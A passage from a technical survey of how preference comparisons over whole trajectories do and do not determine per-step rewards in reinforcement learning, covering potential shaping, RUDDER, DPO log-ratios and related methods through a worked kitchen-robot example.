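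Okudo and Yamada prove that their bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but their proof sums rewards over infinitely many steps, so the leftover term disappears. In an episode of fixed length, the agent would keep a bonus for every subgoal it had reached, unless the potential dropped to zero at the end of the episode.

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues allow the potential to depend on any variables at all, including earlier episodes of training, and they deal with the end of the episode explicitly. They show that the optimal policies survive if, at every step t of an episode of N steps, the expected value of

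γᴺ⁻ᵗ Φ(end) − Φ(now)

does not depend on the action that the agent is about to take. A potential that depends only on the past and ends at zero satisfies this condition, but so do others. In the paper's own method, the agent receives its bonuses as usual, for example for exploring unfamiliar states, and at the last step loses their total, adjusted for the discount. The later paper by Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues generalises the method. Each bonus may be taken back at any step from the one at which the agent received it, all at once or in parts, as long as the deductions add up to the whole bonus.

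The theorem still applies to the original method, even though the potential that the two papers use to describe it is not zero at the end and refers to bonuses the agent has yet to receive. Every bonus is eventually cancelled in full, so each trajectory's return stays the same. If the bonuses depend only on what has happened so far in the episode, the theorem supplies a second potential for the same rewards. This potential equals the bonuses received so far minus any deductions, all scaled up to offset the discount, and it reaches zero at the end.

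Bahrpeyma explains when a guarantee has to refer to histories. If a potential depends only on the state and the step number, adding the step number to the state is enough. If it depends on a short summary of the past that the agent can update as it goes, adding that summary is enough. In the kitchen, the summary would be whether the robot has rinsed. If no such summary exists, Bahrpeyma concludes that the guarantee must be stated over histories. This is because each Φ(hₜ) in the telescoping sum cancels only against the same number one step later. When u and v differ, the robot's state at the chopping board corresponds to two different numbers, and no function of that state alone can give both.

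A converse also holds for histories, but for a different problem. Bahrpeyma describes work by Lidayan and colleagues (2025) on agents that must learn efficiently across many tasks, using everything they have experienced so far. For these agents, a bonus preserves the best possible learning strategy exactly when it comes from a potential on the whole interaction history. That result concerns strategies averaged over an uncertain world, while the theorem for comparisons concerns the return of each individual trajectory.

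### Return-equivalent rewards

Reinforcement learning has a name for rewards that differ in timing but agree in total. In *RUDDER*, which presents a learning method for delayed rewards, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) consider decision processes whose transitions are Markov but whose rewards need not be. They call two such processes return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. The processes are strictly return-equivalent if each trajectory also has the same expected return in both.

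Comparisons correspond to the strict version of return-equivalence, so they can reveal a reward change that makes no difference to any policy's expected return in a given environment. Suppose the kitchen robot always tries to rinse, so that whether R or N occurs depends only on the tap, which works half the time. Now suppose a new reward adds 1 to the return of each trajectory without a rinse and subtracts 1 from each trajectory with one. The two changes cancel on average for every policy, so the old and new rewards are return-equivalent in the weaker sense. But RW and NW now have returns of −1 and 1, so labellers who follow the new reward choose RW over NW only 11.9% of the time, instead of 50%.

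Comparisons cannot distinguish two rewards exactly when their returns differ by the same constant on every trajectory, and this is what return-equivalent means from here on. Strict equivalence is the case where the constant is zero. In terms of potentials, the constant is k, and strict equivalence requires Φ to be zero at the start as well as at the end.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues treat potential shaping as a special case of reward redistribution, which divides a trajectory's return among its steps in a new way. To make the added rewards sum to zero, they subtract from the potential the amount

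c = (Φ(first) − γᵀ Φ(last)) / (1 − γᵀ),

where first and last refer to state-action pairs and T is the number of steps. But this c depends on how the trajectory ends. Unless the potential has the same value at every ending, different trajectories need different amounts, and the reward for the first step would then depend on events that have not yet happened. The paper also offers another solution, a single new final state added to the environment. If the potential is zero in that state, this is the same remedy as the one from 2017.

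RUDDER calls a redistribution causal if the reward for a step depends only on what has happened up to that point. By the theorem, every causal redistribution of a history-dependent reward is potential shaping on the tree of histories, with some history potential. A rule that rewards the rinse only if the robot later chops is not causal, because the branch for rinsing would need two different rewards, depending on whether the robot later chops. To become causal, the rule would have to wait until the robot chops to give the reward.

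## How methods choose one split of the return

Any method that turns judgements of whole trajectories into step rewards has to pick a history potential, because the judgements don't determine one. Researchers rarely describe the choice this way. They define what a step's reward should measure or choose a network architecture, and that decision determines the potential.

### Leaving the return on the last step

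The simplest choice is the late-credit reward, which puts the whole return on the last step. Developers of language models commonly use it. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which a reward model scores the finished answer and the training algorithm adds that score at the final token (a token is a word or part of a word). The earlier tokens carry only a penalty for departing from the model's starting behaviour.

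Delayed rewards slow learning. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that temporal-difference methods, which pass value estimates back from each step to the one before, need a number of updates that grows exponentially with the delay. Averaging the returns of complete episodes avoids this problem, but the averages are noisy because they include the effects of everything else that happened later. RUDDER and its successors split the return to speed up learning, not to find out what a labeller thought of each step.

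### Rewarding changes in the forecast

RUDDER uses completed episodes to train a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that carries a memory along a sequence. At every step, the network predicts the final return from what has happened so far. The reward for a step is the change in that prediction.

Suppose the kitchen robot picks each action with probability one half and the predictions are perfect. At the start, the expected return is the average of 1, 0, −2 and 0, which is −0.25. It rises to 0.5 if the robot rinses and falls to −1 if it skips the rinse.

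| Step | Forecast before | Forecast after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rinse | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Chop after rinsing | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wait after rinsing | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Skip the rinse | −0.25 | −1 | −0.75 |
| Chop without rinsing | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Wait without rinsing | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The totals are 1.25 for RC, 0.25 for RW, −1.75 for NC and 0.25 for NW. Each is 0.25 above the original return, so every difference between returns is correct. The potential that turns the late-credit reward into this one is the expected return at each unfinished history and zero on complete trajectories. RUDDER itself also preserves the original returns by leaving the opening −0.25 in the first reward, which is then 0.5 for rinsing and −1 for skipping.

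Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a split optimal if the rewards still to come always sum to zero on average. In the table, chopping and waiting after a rinse earn 0.5 and −0.5, so the robot can judge the rinse by its immediate reward alone. They also prove that in an optimal split, each step's expected reward is the difference between two successive Q-values, where a Q-value is the expected future return from taking a given action in a given state and then following a given policy.

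The split therefore depends on the policy. If the robot always acted as well as possible, the forecast would be 1 at the start, 1 after a rinse and 0 after skipping it. Rinsing would then earn 0 and skipping would earn −1. The labellers' answers don't change with the policy, but the reward for rinsing drops from 0.75 to 0. The largest reward in the table, 1 for waiting beside dirty vegetables, is also misleading if we read it as a labeller's opinion. Waiting earns that much only because the robot might have chopped them instead.

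*Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2022) replaces the neural network's forecast with a technique that biologists use to line up related protein sequences. It aligns a few successful demonstrations, scores how well the beginning of a new episode matches them, and rewards each change in the score. As in RUDDER, a correction at the end makes up any difference between the rewards so far and the actual return. Because this correction gives the right total for any function of the past, even a table of random numbers, a correct total is no evidence that a method has found the important steps.

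Patil and colleagues test whether methods detect important steps in a small task where the agent has to collect a key and then open a chest. They train on 2, 5 or 10 episodes and count an important step as detected if its reward is above the average for the episode. Over 1,000 test episodes and ten repetitions, alignment detects 96% of these steps on average and the LSTM detects 46%. The test checks whether a method finds the steps that lead to success. The designers knew these steps because they had built the task, and they did not use a labeller's opinion of the key.

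There is strong evidence that RUDDER speeds up learning on small tasks. Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested it on three, with 100 trials at each delay, and counted the episodes an agent needed to reach 90% of the best expected return. In one task, the agent could defuse a time bomb for a reward at the end of the episode, but earned small immediate rewards for running away. RUDDER was significantly faster than every alternative on all three tasks. On one task, the alternatives included several forms of potential-based shaping, which were much slower. But RUDDER's own split is potential-based shaping on histories, so this result is evidence against the potentials tried, not against shaping in general.

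The evidence from 52 Atari games is weaker. Adding RUDDER to a standard learning algorithm sped up learning on 32 games and slowed it on 20. Final scores were higher on 29 games and lower on 23. Tossing a coin 52 times would give a division at least that uneven about half the time. The paper reports considerable gains on four games chosen for their long delays. It also warns that a redistribution can introduce spurious rewards, since an error in the forecast at one step becomes a reward when the forecast changes. None of these experiments could reveal a labeller's step values, because they measured only how quickly and how well agents learned.

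### Log-ratios between two language models

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It starts from a reference model, π_ref, and adjusts a copy, π, until the differences between the two account for the labellers' choices. For each token a that follows the text h, the implied reward is

λ log [π(a | h) / π_ref(a | h)].

The penalty weight λ sets how strongly training discourages departures from the reference. (Rafailov and colleagues call it β, but here β already stands for the labeller's reliability.) Since h contains the prompt and every token so far, it is a history, and the possible answers to a prompt form a tree.

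Rafailov and colleagues show that if π is the best policy for some reward r under this penalty, the log-ratio equals

r(h, a) + V(next history) − V(h).

This is potential shaping without a discount. The potential V is the soft value, which is zero on finished answers and elsewhere satisfies

V(h) = λ log Σ π_ref(a | h) exp([r(h, a) + V(next history)] / λ), summed over the possible tokens a.

To apply this to the kitchen, treat the robot's two actions as tokens, let the reference choose each with probability one half, and set λ to 1. The soft value after a rinse is log(½e¹ + ½e⁰) = 0.620. After skipping the rinse it is log(½e⁻² + ½e⁰) = −0.566, and at the start it is log(½e⁰·⁶²⁰ + ½e⁻⁰·⁵⁶⁶) = 0.193. The resulting rewards can be set beside the earlier ones:

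| Step or trajectory | Change in expected value | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Rinse | 0.75 | 0.427 |
| Chop after rinsing | 0.5 | 0.380 |
| Wait after rinsing | −0.5 | −0.620 |
| Skip the rinse | −0.75 | −0.760 |
| Chop without rinsing | −1 | −1.434 |
| Wait without rinsing | 1 | 0.566 |
| Total for RC | 1.25 | 0.807 |
| Total for RW | 0.25 | −0.193 |
| Total for NC | −1.75 | −2.193 |
| Total for NW | 0.25 | −0.193 |

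Under both splits, RC is 1 above RW, RW is 2 above NC, and RW and NW are equal, so no comparison could distinguish the two splits.

The requirement that probabilities add up to 1 determines the log-ratio split. It forces the average of exp(reward/λ), weighted by the reference model, to equal 1 after every history. In the expected-value split, the rewards themselves average to zero after every history. A very large λ brings the log-ratios close to the expected-value split, and a λ near zero brings them close to the split for a robot that always acts as well as possible. So the same answers from labellers could make rinsing appear to be worth almost 0.75, or 0.427, or almost nothing, depending on the training setting λ.

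Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent one member of each class of step-by-step rewards that induce the same preferences, although they describe it as able to represent any step-by-step reward. The choice of member also explains why the log-ratios of preferred and rejected answers often both fall during DPO training, even as the gap between them widens. A token's average log-ratio under the reference model can never be positive, because it equals −λ times a measure of how far the trained and reference models differ. At the robot's first step, this average is about −0.17. A negative reward for a typical token is therefore not evidence that labellers disliked it.

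The evidence that log-ratios locate the right tokens is still qualitative. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small language model, Pythia 2.8B, on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. In one example, they inserted a false salary and a more senior position into a correct summary of a post about a job offer. The log-ratios changed mainly at the false details. They call for a larger study.

The soft value is useful in practice because it forecasts how well an answer can continue. The paper shows that looking for the most probable answer under the trained model amounts to a search guided by this forecast. Tracking five partial answers at once, instead of one, improved win rates by 10–15% on 256 test prompts, as judged by GPT-4. With more than five, the answers became much longer and the win rate fell.

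### Fitting the sum and preferring smooth rewards

Another approach fits step rewards directly so that their sum matches the return. For a trajectory of T steps the loss is

(G(τ) − Σ r̂ₜ)²,

where r̂ₜ is the fitted reward at step t. With comparisons, the Bradley-Terry likelihood takes the place of the squared error, but it too depends only on the sum. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, call the problem ill-posed, because there are far fewer trajectory labels than steps. Some solutions fit every return and are of little use to a learner.

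Their method began as a way to save computation. Instead of adding up all T rewards, it picks K steps at random, adds up their rewards and multiplies the result by T/K. The estimate is right on average, but its random error adds a penalty to the loss:

T² × (variance of the rewards within the trajectory) × (1/K) × (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1)).

The penalty favours rewards that vary little within a trajectory, and it disappears when K = T. In the kitchen, the smoothest history-dependent reward that reproduces all four returns exactly gives 0.25 for rinsing, then 0.75 for chopping or −0.25 for waiting. It gives −0.5 for skipping the rinse, then −1.5 for chopping or 0.5 for waiting. After the first step, the potential is half the expected return. A heavy penalty would also distort the totals, because fitting the returns less closely could then reduce the loss.

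Ren and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking and running robots, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and a single reward at the end. With K = 64 and 30 runs per task, it generally learned faster and reached better policies than RUDDER and other methods. Without the variance penalty, it did worse in most tasks, so the preference for smoothness helped.

How well smoothness matches the underlying rewards depends on the task. In *Likelihood Reward Redistribution*, Xiao and Jiao (2025) measured the correlation between successive rewards in several simulated environments and found 0.92 for a hopping robot but 0.01 for a reaching arm. Their method still uses only the total return as a label, but it gives each step's reward a mean and a standard deviation, so the fit can allow for more uncertainty at some steps than at others. With a fixed standard deviation and no added noise, it reduces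 to the squared-error loss.

A fit to the totals can reliably serve its main purpose, which is to estimate the expected returns of new policies. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that for Markov rewards, a least-squares fit estimates these returns accurately if the data cover the states and actions those policies use. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories. The paper proves a similar result for Bradley-Terry comparisons. The guarantee does not extend to the rewards of single steps, because large errors of opposite sign can cancel in the total.

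### Splits that use hindsight

Unlike the splits so far, an equal split is not causal, because it gives each step the same fraction of the trajectory's return, which depends on later steps. The rinse receives 0.5 if the robot then chops and 0 if it then waits, so an equal split is not a reward function on histories.

The way the return is split doesn't affect a learner that uses only the total for each episode, since the shares add up to the return. Problems arise when the learner estimates a value for each step separately. *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (2020) replaces the reward stored for each step with the normalised return of its trajectory. In the simplest version, the algorithm averages this normalised return over all trajectories containing the same state and action.

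Averaging produces an ordinary reward function but changes the returns. If the kitchen data contain equal numbers of the four trajectories and the algorithm keeps different histories apart, the average shares are:

| Step | Average share |
|---|---|
| Rinse | 0.25 |
| Chop after rinsing | 0.5 |
| Wait after rinsing | 0 |
| Skip the rinse | −0.5 |
| Chop without rinsing | −1 |
| Wait without rinsing | 0 |

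RW now totals 0.25 and NW totals −0.5, although their true returns are equal. The averages give the correct expected return, −0.25, for the policy that collected the data, but not for other policies. The rewards change as the agent improves and collects new data. Ren and colleagues prove that their method produces exactly these averages when K = 1 and all episodes have the same length, provided the reward model is flexible enough. In their experiments, equal shares were a strong and simple baseline but usually produced worse final policies than larger values of K.

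Tools for explaining a neural network's predictions can also introduce hindsight. Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered two such tools, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which divide the predicted return among the steps after the network has seen the entire episode. They preferred to use differences between forecasts, partly because a step's credit can vary widely when it depends on later events.

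### Attention weights

A person judging a video may pay more attention to some moments than to others. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, build this into the choice model. In place of the plain sum of rewards, they use

Σ wₜ r̂ₜ,

where the reward r̂ₜ depends only on the past but the weight wₜ depends on the entire segment. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Since a weight and a reward affect the choice only through their product, a large reward with a small weight can fit as well as a small reward with a large weight.

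The agent then trains on the rewards without the weights. In principle this can change which policy is best, as the following rewards and weights for the kitchen show:

| Trajectory | Rewards | Weights | Weighted sum | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC | 0, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| RW | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| NC | 6, −4 | 0.2, 0.8 | −2 | 2 |
| NW | 6, −2 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0 | 4 |

The weighted sums reproduce the true returns, so the model predicts every comparison correctly. But a robot trained on the plain sums would skip the rinse and wait. Although the rewards are causal, removing the weights changes the total return, not just how it is split between steps.

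Nothing suggests that training tends to find such a perverse solution. Kim and colleagues labelled between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per task themselves and averaged the results over 8 runs. On four tasks in which a four-legged robot navigates a maze, their model scored 49 on average, compared with 20 for a Markov reward, 24 for a history-dependent LSTM without importance weights, and 59 for training on the benchmark's own reward. On four locomotion tasks, their model scored 84, the Markov reward 62, the LSTM 71 and the benchmark's reward 84. The gains on robot manipulation were small.

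The weights seem to reflect real events in an episode. In the paper's two plotted examples, they peak when the robot turns towards the goal or flips over. But the weighted model and the LSTM also use different types of network, so their scores do not isolate the effect of the weights. The scores also do not show whether a labeller valued a moment highly or simply watched it closely.

### Advantages and Q-values as step rewards

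Developers of language models often want a reward for each reasoning step but have labels only for final answers. One solution is to stop after a step, let the model finish the answer many times, and score the results. The average score estimates the step's Q-value. Subtracting the expected return before the step gives its advantage, which measures how much better the step is than the policy's average choice.

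Jia and colleagues show that the two are not interchangeable. If μ is any policy and its advantages serve as the step rewards, then every policy π has the expected return

J(π) − J(μ).

Subtracting the constant J(μ) does not change the ranking of policies, even if μ is a poor policy. However, errors in the estimated advantages affect the final policy, and the bound on the resulting loss in performance grows with episode length.

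In the original kitchen, where each action's outcome is certain, the advantages of the uniform policy are the changes in expected value worked out above. The policy's Q-values at the first step are 0.5 for rinsing and −1 for skipping, and at the second step they equal the returns of 1, 0, −2 and 0. The Q-values sum to 0.5 for RW and −1 for NW, a gap of 1.5, but the true gap is 0. Labellers who followed these totals would choose RW over NW 82% of the time instead of 50%, so the Q-values are not return-equivalent to the original reward. The first step's Q-value already includes the expected reward from the second step, so the sum counts the second step's reward twice, once as a forecast and once as the actual reward. Advantages subtract the previous forecast at each step, which makes their sum telescope. The averaged equal shares above are the same Q-values divided by two, the number of steps,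 and have the same fault.

Double counting can change the best policy. Jia and colleagues give an example with two steps in which only the second earns a reward. If the agent first goes left, it can then earn 1 or 0. If it goes right, it can earn 2/3 or 1/2. Let μ be a policy that goes left and always takes the worse option at the second step. Its Q-values at the first step are 0 for left and 1/2 for right. If Q-values are used as rewards, the best route on the left adds up to 0 + 1 = 1, and the best on the right to 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6. An agent trained on them goes right and earns 2/3, when it could have earned 1 by going left. If advantages are used instead, the best routes add up to 1 on the left and 2/3 on the right, which are their true returns.

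When outcomes are random, advantages still rank policies correctly, but they may no longer agree with every comparison. For example, the robot that always tries to rinse has a tap that works half the time. Trying is its only first action, so the advantage is 0 whether or not water comes out. If the robot then chops or waits with equal probability, the advantages add up to −0.5 for RW and 1 for NW, although the true returns are equal. Rewarding changes in the forecast ranks policies correctly and also agrees with the comparisons, but the robot then receives −0.75 whenever the tap is dry.

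## Assumptions and data that pin down per-step rewards

The design of each return-splitting method determines how the return is divided among steps, whatever the labellers had in mind. To determine the split from the labellers' answers, an analyst has to assume more about the reward or ask about something other than complete trajectories.

### One number for each state, action and step

The usual assumption is a Markov reward rₜ(s, a), which assigns one number to each state and action at each step t. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, work out how much comparisons determine about such a reward. They use no discount and assume that any state-action pair can follow any other, so labellers can judge every sequence of H pairs.

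Their argument swaps one pair at a time. Take a trajectory, replace the pair (s, a) at step t with (s′, a′), and leave the other steps as they were. The rest of the return cancels, so the log-odds of the original over the altered trajectory, divided by β, are

rₜ(s, a) − rₜ(s′, a′).

Each step has SA possible state-action pairs, and SA − 1 such comparisons link them all, so H(SA − 1) comparisons cover the whole episode. Further comparisons cannot reveal more than these reward differences. Adding a constant to every reward at one step changes all returns equally, so one constant per step remains undetermined.

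With two states, two actions and ten steps, a Markov reward that can differ at each step has 40 values. Comparisons fix 30 numbers and leave 10 constants undetermined. If the return could be any function of the trajectory, there would be 4¹⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 numbers to learn, and every trajectory would have to appear in at least one comparison. Drago and colleagues give this as their reason for assuming a Markov reward. An analyst can go further and assume that the same function r(s, a) applies at every step, as Ren and colleagues do when they fit rewards to returns. That leaves three differences to learn and one free constant.

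Economists and psychologists worked on the same problem decades earlier, asking when a person's ranking of, say, flats that differ in rent, size and location could come from adding up a score for each attribute. Gérard Debreu gave conditions in 1960, and David Krantz and co-authors set out the general theory, additive conjoint measurement, in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). The central condition, independence, is that a person's preference between two locations must not depend on the rent and size, as long as both flats share them. Independence and some technical conditions are enough when three or more attributes matter, but the theory needs a further condition when only two do. The scores are then unique up to a common unit and a separate constant for each attribute.

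Steps correspond to attributes, and a known β fixes the unit, so again one constant per step remains undetermined. The kitchen robot's returns violate independence because chopping is better than waiting if the robot has rinsed and worse if it hasn't.

### What the answers cost

Thirty questions are enough only if each answer is an exact probability. In practice, labellers have to answer each question many times, and some questions need fewer answers than others. Drago and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of answers needed that grows with 1/V², where V is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the questions and p is the probability of choosing the first trajectory. V is largest when p is one half for every question, so the bound is lowest when each question compares trajectories with similar rewards.

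For example, let the four pairs at one step have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, with β = 1. One design compares each pair with the next one up, and another compares each with the lowest. With n answers per question, the usual large-sample approximation gives the estimated gap between highest and lowest a variance of about 15/n in the first design and 22/n in the second. The first design does better even though it adds up three estimates. An analyst doesn't know the order of the rewards in advance, so the paper includes an algorithm that searches for a good chain of questions. The paper describes the preference for near-ties as a possible drawback of the Bradley-Terry model, since one would expect clear-cut choices to reveal more about what people want.

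Labellers who never made mistakes would reveal only which trajectory is better. Just sorting the four pairs at each of the ten steps would then take 60 questions if the analyst fixed them all in advance, or at most 50 if she chose each one based on earlier answers.

The Markov assumption also reduces the data needed to find a good policy. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study learning from a fixed set of trajectories with one label each. If the return is a sum of Markov rewards and the data cover what the best policy does, on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to find a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best policy's. In general, no method can achieve a lower power of H. Labelling whole trajectories instead of steps adds one of the factors of H, and the dependence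 on H is the same for comparisons as for scores.

Ren and Xie prove, however, that if a trajectory succeeds only when all H of its steps succeed, any method may need on the order of 2ᴴ trajectories to learn anything useful, even with deterministic transitions and good coverage. For 20 steps, that is about a million trajectories.

### Deterministic transitions bring potentials back

The swap argument relies on trajectories that may not exist. Changing the state at one step while keeping the steps around it is possible only if the previous pair can lead to either state. Drago and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation their assumption that trajectories can be constructed at will.

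If the state at the chopping board in the kitchen records whether the vegetables are clean, the reward becomes Markov and has six numbers: one for rinsing, one for skipping the rinse, and four for chopping or waiting in the clean or dirty state. If rinsing always works, no trajectory contains both a rinse and dirty vegetables, so no swap can isolate the rinse. The potential can be k at the start, u in the clean state and v in the dirty one, the same three free numbers as on the tree of histories. Skalse and colleagues note that a reward on states and actions can express any potential shaping when transitions are deterministic.

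If rinsing occasionally fails and leaves the vegetables dirty, any advance for rinsing must be the same whether or not the rinse works, so u and v must be equal. Labellers can also compare a failed rinse followed by waiting with no rinse followed by waiting. Both trajectories have the same state and action at the second step, so any difference in return must come from the rinse.

Under the late-credit reward, both returns are 0 and labellers choose each trajectory half the time. Under the early-credit reward, the trajectory with the failed rinse still earns 1, and labellers choose it 73% of the time. Comparisons can therefore distinguish the two rewards, however rarely the rinse fails, as long as labellers see a failure. But if the reward for rinsing could also depend on the next state, an early-credit reward could give 1 only for a successful rinse, and comparisons could no longer distinguish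 it from the late-credit reward.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Two states at the same step are linked if a single state-action pair can lead to either of them. The potential must be constant within each group of linked states. The number of invisible dimensions is the total number of groups across all steps, counting all the starting states as one group.

| Transitions | Groups at each step | What stays free |
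|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | One for each reachable state | A potential on states and steps |
| Random within separate groups | One for each group | A potential on groups and steps |
| Some pair can lead to every state | One | One constant per step |

In the modified kitchen, the count falls from three to two when the rinse can fail.

The rule limits a claim in *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang et al., 2023). The paper treats the return as a sum of unobserved Markov rewards and claims that states, actions and returns identify the reward function, along with a causal graph of which parts of the state and action affect it. Suppose a robot always starts in a hall, walks to the left or right door, goes through it and ends in the same yard. The left route has a return of 1 and the right route has a return of 0.

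These returns fit a reward of 0.3 for walking to the left door and 0.7 for going through it, but they also fit rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 for the same steps. Both reward functions are Markov and have the same causal graph, since each depends on location and action. Even exact returns cannot distinguish them, so the claim cannot hold for every Markov decision process.

Adding some randomness is not enough to make the per-step rewards identifiable. If chance decides only where the robot stands in front of the door it has chosen, each door still forms its own group with its own potential. The groups merge only if chance can also send the robot to the door it did not choose. Even then, a constant could be subtracted from every first-step reward and added to every second-step reward without changing any route's total, because every route contains one of each step. A proof of identifiability therefore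 needs a condition on the transitions, which a causal graph does not supply.

### Declaring some rewards in advance

An analyst can also remove the potential by declaring some of the rewards. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, explains how economists do this when their data are an expert's actions instead of comparisons. The expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to a potential on states, and declaring the reward of one action in every state removes that potential. In a well-known model of a bus company, that action is replacing an engine, and the cost of a new engine is part of the model.

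The same approach works for comparisons, even when the reward depends on history. The potential is zero on complete trajectories, so each declared reward at the last step fixes the potential just before it. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the start.

In the original kitchen, if we assume that waiting and skipping the rinse always earn 0, the comparisons imply rewards of 0 for rinsing, 1 for chopping after a rinse and −2 for chopping without one. This is the late-credit reward. If we instead assume that chopping and skipping the rinse always earn 0, the same comparisons imply rewards of 3 for rinsing, −1 for waiting after a rinse and 2 for waiting without one.

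Kang calls the declaration a normalisation because it does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. For the same reason, no comparison can show that a declaration is wrong. The 0 and the 3 for rinsing both fit the labellers' answers perfectly, so the analyst can interpret either number only if they know the declared rewards from another source.

### Returns that are linear in known features

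*Dueling RL* (2021), by Saha, Pacchiano and Lee, avoids the exponential number of trajectories in a different way. It describes each trajectory by a list of d known numbers, its features, and assumes that the return is a weighted sum of them. Write z(τ) for the features and w for the unknown weights. Comparing two trajectories then reveals

w · [z(τ₁) − z(τ₂)].

The features may depend on the whole trajectory, so this assumption does not require a Markov reward.

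Two sets of weights give the same probabilities exactly when their difference is orthogonal to every feature difference. The comparisons therefore determine the weights only along the directions that the feature differences span.

For the kitchen, use three features that equal 1 if the robot rinsed, if it chopped, and if it did both, and 0 otherwise:

| Trajectory | Rinsed | Chopped | Both | Return |
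|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RW | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NC | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| NW | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The comparisons determine all three weights, which are 0, −2 and 3. If we add a fourth feature for the litres of water used, and every rinse uses two litres, the comparisons determine only the sum of the weight on rinsing and twice the weight on water, because the two features always change together. If we added a feature for the number of actions, the comparisons would not constrain its weight at all, because every trajectory has two actions.

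The Markov result is the special case in which each combination of state, action and step has its own feature, equal to 1 if the trajectory contains that combination and 0 otherwise. In the ten-step example there are 40 features, and the differences between trajectories' feature vectors span 30 dimensions. A separate feature for each trajectory would allow any return function, and the differences would again span all 1,048,575 dimensions.

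How much the linear assumption helps therefore depends on the features, which the analyst has to choose before seeing the data. In the kitchen example, she would need to know that rinsing and chopping interact, because no weights fit without the third feature.

The weights apply to complete trajectories, so even when they are known, the 3 for doing both could be credited to the rinse in advance or to the chop. One natural rule assigns each feature's weight to the step where the feature changes. The feature for doing both changes when the robot chops, so chopping after a rinse gets a reward of −2 + 3 = 1 and rinsing gets 0. This is the late-credit reward again, but it comes from the rule rather than from the labellers' answers.

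### Comparing fragments

Comparisons of full trajectories don't reveal potentials, because potentials cancel by the end of the episode. Comparing fragments that stop earlier can reveal them. For example, if the robot gets extra reward for rinsing and loses the same amount later, a clip of the rinse alone includes the extra reward but not the deduction.

Theorem 3.8 of Skalse and colleagues shows that if labellers compare all possible fragments of all lengths, following the Bradley-Terry model, their choices determine a Markov reward exactly, including any additive constant, on every transition that can occur. The proof compares a single transition with an empty fragment, which has a return of 0. The log-odds of preferring the transition, divided by β, therefore equal its reward. For example, if β = 1 and a labeller prefers the transition 73% of the time, its reward is about 1.

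A real labeller probably wouldn't compare a video with no video. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens if fragments have a minimum or maximum length, but a simple case shows that clips of one fixed length may not be enough to determine per-step rewards. In this case, a robot alternates forever between picking up an item and putting it down, and every clip shows two steps with no discount. Adding 1 to the reward for each pick-up and subtracting 1 from the reward for each put-down leaves every clip's total unchanged, because every clip contains one of each.

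The theorem also assumes that labellers count only what happens within the fragment. But a labeller may prefer a clip of someone rinsing vegetables because of what rinsing makes possible later. If she adds the best return achievable after the clip, rinsing is worth 1 and skipping 0, so she picks rinsing 73% of the time. An analyst who applied the theorem would conclude that rinsing earns 1 more than skipping, although under the late-credit reward both earn 0. Comparing fragments removes the ambiguity in the reward only if the analyst knows how labellers treat the future.

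History-dependent rewards raise another problem, since a fragment may leave out the past on which its reward depends. In the original kitchen, a clip of the robot chopping looks the same whether or not it has rinsed, but the reward is 1 in one case and −2 in the other. Labellers have to guess. If a labeller thinks half the time that the robot has rinsed, and answers accordingly, she chooses chopping over waiting with probability

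½ × 0.731 + ½ × 0.119 = 0.425.

The analyst would infer a reward of −0.30 for chopping, which is wrong in both cases. If the labeller assumed a rinse 90% of the time, the inferred reward would be 0.71. More data would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to either true reward.

If labellers watch the entire history but judge only the last step, they don't have to guess what came before. Theorem 3.8 then applies with each history treated as a state, and the comparisons identify the reward on every branch of the tree. Without a further assumption, however, answers about one branch give no information about another, so the comparisons have to cover every branch. With two actions and 20 steps, there are about two million.

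It may be unrealistic to ask people to watch something and then ignore it, but labellers could instead judge everything from the start up to a stopping point. Comparing a history of t steps with the same history plus one more step reveals γᵗ times the reward for that step, because the earlier rewards cancel. If labellers compare only histories of equal length, one constant per step remains undetermined, as in the Markov case. In the kitchen example, one extra question is enough, namely whether rinsing or skipping is better if the episode stops there. The answer raises the number of identified dimensions from three to four and distinguishes the late-credit reward from the early-credit one.

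### The price of a false Markov assumption

If the true reward depends on history, an analyst who assumes a Markov reward will recover definite per-step rewards, but the returns will be wrong. Drago and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent acting optimally under the fitted reward loses at most 2√η of true expected return, where η is the sum of the squared differences between the true and fitted returns over all trajectories.

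Replacing the true returns with the fitted ones changes any policy's expected return by at most the largest error on a single trajectory. Under the fitted returns, the agent's policy does at least as well as the policy that is best under the true returns, so its true loss is at most twice the largest error. That error is at most √η, which gives the stated bound.

Rinsing and chopping put the theorem to the test. The best fit with one number for each action at each step, in the sense of least squares, is:

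| Trajectory | True return | Fitted return | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
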